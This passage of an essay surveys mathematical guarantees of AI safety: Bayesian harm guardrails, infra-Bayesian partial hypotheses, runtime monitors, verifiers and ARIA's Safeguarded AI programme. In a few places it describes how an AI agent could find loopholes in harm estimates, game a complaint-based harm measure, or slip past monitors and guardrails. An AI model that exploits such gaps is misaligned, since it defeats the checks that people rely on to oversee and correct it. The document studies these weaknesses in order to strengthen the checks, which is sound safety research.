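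Bengio and colleagues use a similar pair of models to deal with tampering. In the first model, the harm variable records whether harm occurred, and in the second it records whether a sensor reported harm. The two agree while the sensor works, so a small enough α will probably keep both in the set until the first failure. If the first model counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a failure, the data favour the second model, so the guardrail may not block later attempts.

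### Why the guardrail may block too much

A model can also fit all the data and wrongly predict that a harmless action will cause harm. "The plant runs normally until someone opens valve 7, and then it explodes" fits every record in which valve 7 stayed shut. With a low enough α, a guardrail that includes this model will never let the agent open the valve. Bengio and colleagues list such over-caution first among their open problems and suggest a mentor as a possible remedy. The mentor could refute the model by opening the valve safely, but would still have to demonstrate each kind of action that the agent needs.

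Their other problems concern the oracle. They could compute exact posteriors in the bandit experiment because it had only 1,024 models. For realistic settings, they propose *amortized inference*, training a neural network in advance to estimate posterior probabilities quickly. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that these estimates can approach the true posterior given more computing power, without more data. But even an exact posterior may give the true model little weight when data are scarce, which is the case the cautious bound is meant for.

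The cautious bound is also much more sensitive to estimation errors than the average, because it depends on small weights, which are hard to estimate well. If the network gives model E a weight of 0.2% instead of 1%, the averaged probability of harm falls only from 3.7% to 3.0%. But with α at 0.005, the guardrail drops E, and the bound falls from 90% to 30%.

Current language models are unreliable sources of such numbers. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the models' probability judgements violate simple rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A guardrail that relied on such a model could approve or block the same action depending on how someone phrased the question.

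The guardrail also must search for the worst model each time the agent proposes an action, and stopping early can make the bound too low. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling methods that concentrate on promising candidates, but accept that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also worry that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the harm estimates. If so, the errors would be worst for the actions the agent proposes.

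A complete model of the world would be too large to search. People facing a dangerous decision usually think of partial stories about what could go wrong, and Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from similar partial explanations, though they leave open how to do it. Such bounds might also remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to one correct model of everything, which all their theorems require.

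### LawZero's Predictor

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build something like the oracle. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, the Predictor, trained to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The developers must never reward it for the effects of its answers, so that training gives it no incentive to steer events.

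The Predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates the probability of harm with and without the release. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least some threshold. These estimates approximate the posterior average, and the guardrail does not look for a worst model. If the five models above describe the release, and the probability of harm without it is 1%, the log-odds rise by 1.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would release the answer even though model E puts the probability of harm at 90%.

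The paper's main theorem is about a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and suppose that training multiplies the share in each group by at most K. Then:

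> P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ K × R

If R is one in a billion and K is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the groups, so the bound depends entirely on R and K. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that nobody can compute either in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one group would show that R is not small, but finding none would not show that R is small.

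They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can do severe psychological harm to 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000. They present this figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But errors can have a common cause, as with the plant's two safeguards. A Predictor that misreads one manipulative way of speaking may misread it in every conversation. If the 10,000 errors always occurred together, the share would be 1%.

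The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior's predictions, so if model E were true, a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would still output 3.7%. The theorem does not cover harm from unintended errors caused by too little data or computing power.

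## What if the truth is in none of the models?

All the bounds so far depend on coverage, the condition that the true model is in the set. Without it, the real probability of harm can be anything.

### Snow on the sensors

Suppose a self-driving car brakes if its camera, lidar or radar detects an obstacle, and tests show that each sensor misses between 1% and 2% of obstacles. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an engineer can multiply the failure rates of such sensors if they fail independently. If the sensors fail independently in every model in the set, the models give an upper limit of 2% × 2% × 2%, or 8 in a million, on the probability that all three miss an obstacle.

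But suppose wet snow covers all three sensors for one obstacle in 500. The car then misses about 2,000 obstacles per million, which is 250 times the bound. The tests of each sensor were still accurate, because the snow accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of each sensor's miss rate.

| What the analyst assumes | Obstacles missed by all three sensors, per million |
|---|---|
| Independent sensors, each missing 1–2% | at most 8 |
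| Independent sensors, each missing exactly 1.5% | 3.4 |
| Each sensor missing 1–2%, with any dependence | at most 20,000 |
| True figure, with the snow | about 2,000 |

Testing each sensor more thoroughly would make the analyst more confident but would not correct the error. If the tests narrowed each miss rate to 1.5%, the bound would fall to 3.4 in a million, but the true figure would stay the same.

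Bayesian updating doesn't solve this either, because Bayes's rule only compares the models with each other. If all three sensors miss the same obstacle, the odds of a 2% miss rate against a 1% miss rate increase by a factor of 8. But every model treats the sensors as independent, so the bound can never rise above 8 in a million, however many obstacles the car hits.

### Does the guarantee assume what it should prove?

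The harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues hold only if the true model has a positive prior weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this makes the guarantee circular, because for a system that works in open-ended settings, someone would have to check that its models are accurate wherever harm is possible, which is the original safety problem in another form. The essay is unsigned, and LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against text written with language models, so the argument can be judged only on its merits.

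This argument seems right about open-ended systems, where nobody can list everything that matters. It is less convincing for a machine with a narrow job. An engineer can look for conditions, such as snow, that could affect several of a car's sensors at once, without knowing how the car will drive. And an accurate set of models is not enough to show that a policy is safe, so the proof is still useful.

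Dalrymple and colleagues reply to a related objection, that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to someone who would rather rely on testing, since testing also needs assumptions. But a reviewer can read every assumption on the engineer's list without noticing that the list leaves out snow.

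The essay also claims that the guarantee fails completely if the true model is missing, which is too strong for a fixed set of models. If the true model is within a total variation distance e of some model in the set, the probability of harm is at most e above the bound. The analyst then needs a reason to believe that e is small.

### A budget for model error

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for model error step by step. Suppose that a policy provably meets its safety specification for n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The policy then meets the specification in reality with probability at least:

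> (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.001, the guaranteed probability of making no errors is 99.0% for 10 steps, 90.5% for 100 and 36.8% for 1,000. The formula assumes that e limits the probability of an error at each step given no earlier errors. If e only limits the overall probability of an error at each step, the guaranteed figure is 1 − ne, which is 90% for 100 steps and zero for 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. This reduces n, but ten runs of 10 steps have the same total budget as one run of 100 steps. Shorter runs help only if people learn something between them or the shorter horizon allows a more accurate model.

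It is hard to know e. An engineer could estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. By the zero-failure rule, the engineer needs 2,995 steps without a model error to be 95% confident that e is below 0.001. To keep the total error over 100 steps below one in a million, e would have to be below one in 100 million, and showing that would take about 300 million steps without an error. The engineer would also have to recognize an error at a single step, which is often impossible with a probabilistic model. For example, if the model gives rain a probability of 10% and it rains, the model may still be right.

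A value of e measured under one policy may also be far too low for another. Suppose a map is right about 999 roads in 1,000 but shows a bridge that no longer exists. Drivers on their usual routes rarely need that bridge, but a program that searches the map for the shortest route will choose it repeatedly because it looks like a shortcut.

Some results in learning theory have a similar error term, which grows with the number of steps and with the distance between the real environment and the learner's models. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that these results usually require the models to be close to reality in every state, whereas realistic approximations often fail in particular regions. The car's model, for example, is nearly perfect in dry weather but useless in wet snow, so a single value of e would be too high on most days and much too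 low on the few days with wet snow.

An error budget e is well supported only if the engineer has a long record of the same model used with the same policy in the same conditions. Otherwise e is a judgement, like the chance in Ord and colleagues' formula that an argument is flawed.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

An analyst can also make each hypothesis less specific, so that one of them is more likely to be true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel do this in *infra-Bayesianism*, where each hypothesis is a credal set that fixes some facts and leaves the rest open.

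Appel and Kosoy expect complete models to fail because the physical world is far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent cannot work with an exact description of it. The problem is worse if the world contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy is in some class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and if Alice learns to play that strategy, Bob's assumption is false. Finding a general and natural class that avoids this is an open question, known as the grain of truth problem.

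Kosoy's standard example of a less specific hypothesis is an endless sequence of bits. Each even-numbered bit is a fair coin flip, whatever came before it, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. They may follow a rule, come from a person or depend on earlier bits. The hypothesis is true as long as the even bits are fair, and it gives these probabilities:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The next ten even bits are all 1 | 1 in 1,024 |
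| An even bit equals the odd bit just before it | exactly 1/2 |
| An even bit equals the odd bit just after it | anything from 0 to 1 |
| The next odd bit is 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |

The second and third rows differ because whoever sets an odd bit can copy the even bit before it but cannot predict the even bit after it. If harm depends on an odd bit, the worst-case bound may be 100%. For the car, a hypothesis of this kind would limit each sensor's miss rate to 2% without specifying how the sensors depend on each other. The resulting bound is the 20,000 in a million from the earlier table, which holds even with the snow but is 2,500 times the bound for independent sensors.

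Why not assume that the odd bits are fair as well? In an interview, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that a wrong guess about the odd bits can stop a Bayesian from learning the even ones. Suppose that 90% of the odd bits are really 1s and that the Bayesian has two models:

| | Even bits that are 1 | Odd bits that are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% |
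| Model B | 60% | 80% |
| Truth | 50% | 90% |

Model A is right about the even bits, but B is much closer on the odd bits. If evidence accumulates at its average rate, it favours B by a factor of about 11,000 after 30 bits of each kind. The Bayesian therefore becomes almost certain of B and predicts too many 1s among the even bits. If both hypotheses make no prediction about the odd bits, only the even bits count as evidence, and after about 150 of them the evidence favours a 50% chance of a 1 over a 60% chance by a factor of 20.

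A Bayesian can avoid this failure by combining every model of the even bits with every model of the odd bits, so that evidence about one kind does not change its beliefs about the other. But its predictions for the odd bits may still be wrong, so a decision that depends on them has no guarantee. Kosoy's agent instead follows the maxmin rule over the credal set. If the truth is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the minimum it calculated.

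### Learning from a betting market

An agent usually has many such hypotheses and has to learn which ones are true. Appel and Kosoy model this learning with an imaginary betting market. In each round the market issues a forecast, and each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against any forecast outside that hypothesis's credal set. The bettor for "even bits are fair" bets whenever the market gives an even bit a probability other than 1/2, and never bets on an odd bit.

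The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. If the forecasts kept straying outside the set of a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than all the money, which is impossible. So the forecasts have to approach that set. With 1,000 hypotheses, one of them true, there is a 95% probability that the expected squared errors add up to no more than 10.6, however long the run. (The errors are distances from the forecast to the set, in a measure known as Hellinger distance.)

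Infra-Bayesianism also has an update rule that avoids the dynamic inconsistency described earlier. Under this rule, an agent that plans an action for a sunny day still prefers that action when the day is sunny. Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent rule.

### What a regret bound guarantees

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies partial hypotheses to a bandit problem in which each arm has an unknown credal set of outcomes. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average total but not the split. The learner has to find timings that keep waiting times short even under the worst split.

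The learner's *regret* measures how much it loses by not knowing the true hypothesis from the start:

> regret = T × (the best worst-case reward of any arm) − expected total reward over T rounds

Kosoy proves that the regret in this example grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. This guarantee relies on a less demanding standard of comparison. If everyone goes to the beach all summer, the learner does not have to find other timings that might have worked better. But several hypotheses can be true at once. If the learner also has the hypothesis that most trips go to the beach, Appel and Kosoy's result means it must do about as well as that hypothesis guarantees.

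A regret bound concerns total reward, not the probability of harm. To connect the two, let the reward be 1 for a round without harm and 0 for a round with harm. Let h be the lowest worst-case probability of harm that any arm has under the true hypothesis. Then:

> expected number of harmful rounds ≤ T × h + regret

Suppose that one arm never causes harm, so h is zero, and that the regret is √T. The learner may still cause 100 harms in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. The rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, which may be good enough if the harms are traffic delays, but not if a single harm is a catastrophe.

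The way these learners explore is also a problem for safety. A simple version of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm starts with a small region of average outcomes that it treats as possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case within the region, plays it many times and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region to include it. It therefore does not account for many bad outcomes until they happen. A guardrail against catastrophe must instead start with a large set of models and remove some as evidence comes in.

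Learning can also take a very long time. For a system with S states and A actions that runs in episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of about H√(S³AT) over T episodes. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees an average loss below 0.01 per episode only after 5 billion episodes. The learner may do much better, but this isn't guaranteed. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the reward is linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. They prove that several small generalizations of this problem are NP-hard.

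All these results still require a true hypothesis in the class. This requirement is weaker than before, and adding the hypothesis "anything can happen" always meets it. But that hypothesis guarantees nothing, so a useful bound depends on a true hypothesis that is specific enough to limit the harm.

In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen are trying to extend Bengio and colleagues' harm bound to partial models, which can make predictions at some steps and not at others. A weather model, for example, is active only when the next observation is about the weather. The work is available as a poster, not a full paper. They report a proof that if the set contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate at the steps when that model is active. They say they are confirming similar results for the harm bound, but they list their next theorem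 as future work. A guarantee of this kind would not cover harm at a step when no accurate model was active.

### Claims that hold in every possible world

The most extreme way to ensure coverage is to include every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank this highest, at level 5, on their scale of world models. It works for claims about what a program outputs for each input, but hardly ever for claims about future events. For any dose of a drug, there is a possible world in which it harms the patient, and there is another in which giving no dose is fatal. The upper probability of harm over all possible worlds is therefore 100% for every policy.

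| Provable for every input | Depends on the world |
|---|---|
| The program never outputs a dose above 5 mg | No patient receives a harmful dose |
| The DNA synthesizer's software rejects every sequence on a list | Nobody makes a pathogen with the synthesizer |
| The login program never opens a session without the right password | Only authorized people get in |

The left-hand claims can be very useful, but the engineer needs a model of the world to get from them to the claims on the right. For the synthesizer, this would be a model of which sequences cause disease. The left-hand claims also assume that the hardware runs the program correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

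They suggest that engineers might model a system's sensors with level-5 rigour but would need weaker models for its interactions with society. One level down, engineers verify the models against the laws of physics. These models could cover outcomes as well as outputs, but building and checking them would take an immense amount of computation.

### Watching for signs that the models are wrong

Engineers can also keep checking whether new data fit the set of models. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring an AI system while it runs and disabling it if its world model appears inaccurate. In their self-driving example, the monitor checks whether the assumptions about driving conditions still hold and switches to a backup system if they do not.

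Suppose lighter snow covers two of the car's three sensors for 1% of obstacles. The third sensor still detects the obstacle, so the car brakes and the monitor records a double miss. Over 500 obstacles, the monitor would record about five double misses. Under the independent models, the expected number is at most 0.6, and the probability of five or more is below 1 in 2,000. The monitor can therefore reject the whole set of models before anyone gets hurt.

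Monitoring catches a departure in time only if the departure leaves traces before it causes harm. If wet snow covers all three sensors, the monitor records no sign of trouble before the collision. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars as they get used to them. A monitor has a good chance of catching this, because the change would probably be gradual and show up as smaller gaps between cars. But an intruder who behaves normally until the attack leaves no such trace, and neither does a plant that explodes the first time someone opens valve 7.

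Some departures also never appear in the data. If a hospital tracks only a patient's symptoms, the monitor will not show that a medicine is slowly damaging the liver. Partial hypotheses have an advantage because the monitor only has to check the facts that they fix. If the even bits stop being fair, the bound may be false and the monitor should raise an alarm. Nothing that happens to the odd bits can make the bound false, because the bound already allows for every possible sequence of odd bits.

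Even a correct alarm may come too late, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs more than four seconds to stop. Turning the controller off would make things worse, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe stop. The backup has its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings, but those can fail too. A backup that pulls over still needs a working sensor to find the side of the road, so the wet snow would disable it as well.

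## Can such bounds be obtained for advanced AI systems?

Engineers can probably obtain a worst-case bound for an advanced AI system if its outputs act on something they know how to model, such as a battery or a pump. For a general agent that deals with people and writes its own software, such a bound is still a hope. Dalrymple and colleagues want to cover both cases eventually with an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*.

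### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

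Suppose an AI system decides when the batteries on a local electricity grid charge and discharge. The *world model* describes how the grid responds to these decisions, to demand and to faults. The *safety specification* is a precise condition on the outcome, such as at most a 1% probability of a blackout this year. The *verifier* proves that the system meets this condition in the world model. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each plan before the batteries follow it.

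Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

| Level | World model | For the batteries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A controller trained on past grid records |
| 1 | A learned simulator that works as a black box | A neural network that predicts the grid's next state |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested by whether they give enough weight to models that people wrote | Learned models that take engineers' published equations seriously |
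| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for lines, batteries and faults, all checked by grid engineers |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The same equations, with proven limits on their error |
| 5 | None, because the claim holds in every possible world | "The controller never requests more than 5 megawatts" |

Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are tests, from improvised checks to automated attacks that use the system's internal workings. A level 6 verifier would cover every input if it ran forever, but nobody knows how much it has missed when it stops. A level 8 verifier also calculates how much is left to check. At level 9, the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the world model is no higher than the stated figure, and at level 10 the proof is short enough for people to read.

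Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. Dalrymple also accepted level 7 for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, although a level 7 estimate can be below the true worst case however long the calculation runs.

A strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator bounds harm only in the simulator, and nobody can inspect the simulator to see how closely it resembles the grid. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that researchers mostly design learned world models to predict, and that these models often leave out the operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and causal links that a safety claim needs. For example, a car's model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how the risk changes when the car's sensors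 get worse.

### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues would rather not predict human behaviour, because they think an accurate model of it would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They therefore suggest modelling people nondeterministically, with a proof that covers a whole set of possible behaviours.

This works well where physics limits what people can do. Suppose a warehouse robot needs half a second to stop and travels half a metre while braking. A person nearby can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, so they can cover at most 1 metre in that time. If the robot starts braking whenever the gap shrinks to 1.5 metres, it will stop before they touch. The engineer doesn't need to know where the person is going, or whether they might stumble.

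Nondeterminism works much less well for a chatbot that gives advice. The reader may follow the advice, ignore it or use it to hurt someone. If the set includes every possible reaction, it includes a harmful use of almost any answer, so the upper probability of harm is close to 100%. To narrow the set, the engineer needs evidence about how people actually react, and so has to predict their behavior, which nondeterminism was supposed to make unnecessary.

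### Why the order of two choices matters

Dalrymple wants world models to combine probabilities with choices left open, and his original thesis for the programme asked for a framework that handles both "within one monad". Here, a *monad* is a rule for chaining uncertain steps. It passes each possible result of one step to the next and collects the final outcomes.

Suppose a delivery drone tosses a fair coin to choose between a northern and a southern route. A crane blocks one of the routes, and nobody knows which. Harm occurs if the drone takes the blocked route.

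| Order of the steps in the program | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Place the crane, then toss the coin | exactly 50% |
| Toss the coin, then place the crane | anything from 0% to 100% |

In the second row, the open choice comes after the toss, so the calculation has to allow for a crane that is always on the drone's route. With ordinary probabilities, programmers can swap two unrelated steps without changing the answer, but here the order matters. If one team models the drone and another models the building site, the bound depends on which model the software runs first. A bound of 50% is too low if the crane driver can see the drone coming, which is worse than a bound of 100% being needlessly high if the crane never moves.

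Participants in an early workshop for the programme asked whether naming the open choices could solve this. Let c be the crane's position. The software calculates the probability of harm for each value of c and takes the worst case only at the end. The probability is 50% for both values, whichever step comes first. If the driver can react to the drone, the modeller uses two names, one for the crane's position after heads and one for its position after tails, and the worst case is 100%. The modeller therefore has to specify who can see what.

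Naming an unknown can also keep its value the same wherever it appears. In the gas-leak example, the probability of a west wind has the same unknown value on both days.

Jack Liell-Cock and Sam Staton's *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) presents a solution based on graded monads and Markov categories. A graded monad labels each step and combines the labels when it chains the steps, so a label can record which open choices a step uses. A Markov category is a general mathematical setting for probability in which unrelated processes can run side by side, so their order does not matter. ARIA funds a project by Staton to apply this kind of mathematics to AI safety.

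Even if software can assemble models consistently, the worst case can still be hard to compute. The robust Bellman equation would let a shared choice differ from step to step, so the software may have to check every combination of the named choices.

### Proofs about a neural network

In principle, a neural network is easy to include in a world model because it is mathematically just a continuous function, but its size makes this difficult. A very small network shows what a verifier has to do.

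Suppose a network controls the temperature of a reactor. Its input is the temperature error x, and its two *ReLU* units each pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The network's correction is:

> u = −0.6 × max(0, x) + 0.6 × max(0, −x)

The next error is x + u + w, where w is a disturbance of at most 2°C in either direction. If x + u stays within 2°C of zero whenever x is within 4°C of zero, the error can never leave the range from −4°C to 4°C. This condition holds because the formula simplifies to x + u = 0.4x, which is at most 1.6°C in either direction.

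A large network has no such simple formula, so a verifier may instead pass intervals through it. If x is between −4 and 4, each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 4, and u is between −2.4 and 2.4. The calculation then allows x + u to be as high as 6.4°C. It has lost the link between x and u, and so includes the impossible case of a large positive error and a large positive correction. As with the wind, splitting the range into equal pieces helps:

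| Pieces | Bound on the size of x + u |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4°C |
| 2 | 4.0°C |
| 4 | 2.8°C |
| 8 | 2.2°C |
| 12 | 2.0°C |

The proof succeeds with 12 pieces. A network with 10 inputs that each needed 12 pieces would have about 62 billion combinations to check, and a camera image can have millions of inputs. The verifier could instead check each pattern of which ReLU units output a positive number, since the network is linear within a pattern. But 100 units can have up to about 10^30 patterns.

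The proof also assumes that the thermometer is accurate. If its reading can be wrong by up to s degrees, x + u can reach 1.6 + 0.6s, so the guarantee holds only if s is at most two thirds of a degree.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director of the programme, accepts in the 2026 version of Dalrymple's thesis that finding a closed-form proof for a network that controls a power grid "may not be tractable". She suggests training a neural network to act as a certificate, like the barrier certificates described earlier. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because a small trusted program checks the result. She expects the check to take far less computation than the search for a certificate, but it must still cover every state, so a large network may again need a great many pieces.

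Statistical tests are easier to scale up because they only require running the controller. If 3,000 simulated runs from random starting conditions cause no harm, the zero-failure rule limits the probability of harm to 0.1% with 95% confidence. This limit applies to the distribution that produced the starting conditions. The limit rises to 1% if it must hold for every real-use distribution in which no condition is more than 10 times as probable as in the tests. A distribution fails this requirement if it includes a condition that the simulator never produces.

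*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, addresses guarantees over a set of distributions. Such methods could apply to systems too large for proofs, but the guarantees would hold only with a stated confidence.

### ARIA changes course

Dalrymple published the first thesis for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, in 2024. He planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent act only within agreed limits, backed by proof certificates. Possible applications included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and running mobile phone networks.

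He looked for problems that scientists understand in principle, where small changes in starting conditions do not make the outcome unpredictable, and where existing controllers allow a comparison. The savings could be large, since balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA (2024).

Dalrymple also hoped to change how countries and companies approach advanced AI. He argued that they might agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative safety guarantees, as long as the research took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems provided more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way.

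In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had cancelled its main machine-learning project. AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the project was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. The project would have run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. Its goals included using simulation to train a controller that had a verified limit on harm and outperformed uncertified controllers. This would have directly tested the kind of bound discussed here.

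ARIA moved the project's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, partly because powerful AI with dangerous uses had become openly available. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The new thesis still aims to combine Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

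The first round of physical applications has produced some useful groundwork. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results for power grids, both described as control methods. One coordinates large numbers of devices such as electric cars and heat pumps, and the other uses AI data centres to help keep the grid's frequency stable. PSAL Oxford does not report a verified limit on harm for either.

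Cybersecurity has a stronger precedent. Engineers in HACMS, an earlier American programme, put formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, into vehicles such as a crewed helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by testers. ARIA is now inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it.

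Such proofs could make a grid's computers much harder to break into, but they would not limit the probability of a blackout caused by a storm.

### What the critics and the authors disagree about

Critics object that the world is too complex to model well enough. In reply, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety strategy makes assumptions. They also argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for an AI system to take control of it, accurate world models must be possible.

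This reply is weaker than it looks. An AI system needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a proof of safety has to account for every way. The system could also adjust its plan while acting, whereas the proof has to be right in advance. And even if the system had an excellent model of the world, people might be unable to audit that model.

Defining harm may be even harder. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may work until a powerful system optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For instance, if harm is measured by user complaints, the system can lower the measured harm by discouraging complaints.

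Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal goal of some kind. They also expect AI to help by finding cases where two proposed definitions disagree. They add that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, it is hard to define a correct reading of every camera image, but easy to say that a car must not hit anyone. This argument is convincing for cars but not for the chatbot, because nobody can define harm to its users even at the level of the whole system.

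The strongest reply to critics concerns the labour that proofs require. Proving even simple properties of ordinary software has taken highly specialized labour, but AI systems could do much of this work, and a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm the result. Progress since 2024 supports this reply. Ammann cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit, a job that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The test involved programming rather than proof, but the two skills are closely related. Dalrymple and colleagues add that once the specifications and tools exist, verifying each new system should take much less work.

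Reducing the work needed to produce proofs would not settle the other two objections. Ammann notes that the easier proofs are to produce, the more trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

### From a battery to a general agent

Whether such a bound can be obtained depends more on the limits on a system's outputs than on its intelligence. If a highly capable AI system proposes tomorrow's charging schedule for the grid's batteries, for example, a verifier can check that list of numbers against the world model without knowing how the system produced it. A more capable system could still be more dangerous, since it might be better at finding schedules that look safe only because of errors in the world model.

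| | Battery scheduler | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Charging rates for the next day | Messages, software, purchases and instructions to others |
| Harm event | Voltage outside fixed limits | Anything people would count as serious harm |
| What people can do | Use power, up to the limits of their connections | React to the agent in any way, including by helping it |
| Time covered | One day, followed by another check | As long as its actions have effects |

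Engineers already have much of what they need for the scheduler, though verifying a large grid may be impractical. The general agent would need a world model that covers much of society, and nobody has shown how to build one that is both accurate and open to inspection. It may be possible to approve some of the agent's actions separately, such as a request to change the battery schedule, but this would not limit the harm the actions could do in combination.

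Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest more modest protections that do not depend on predicting what an agent will do. These include chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time, and switches for turning the hardware off remotely. Such a chip could provably limit how long an agent runs on it, but not what the agent does in that time or whether a copy is running elsewhere.
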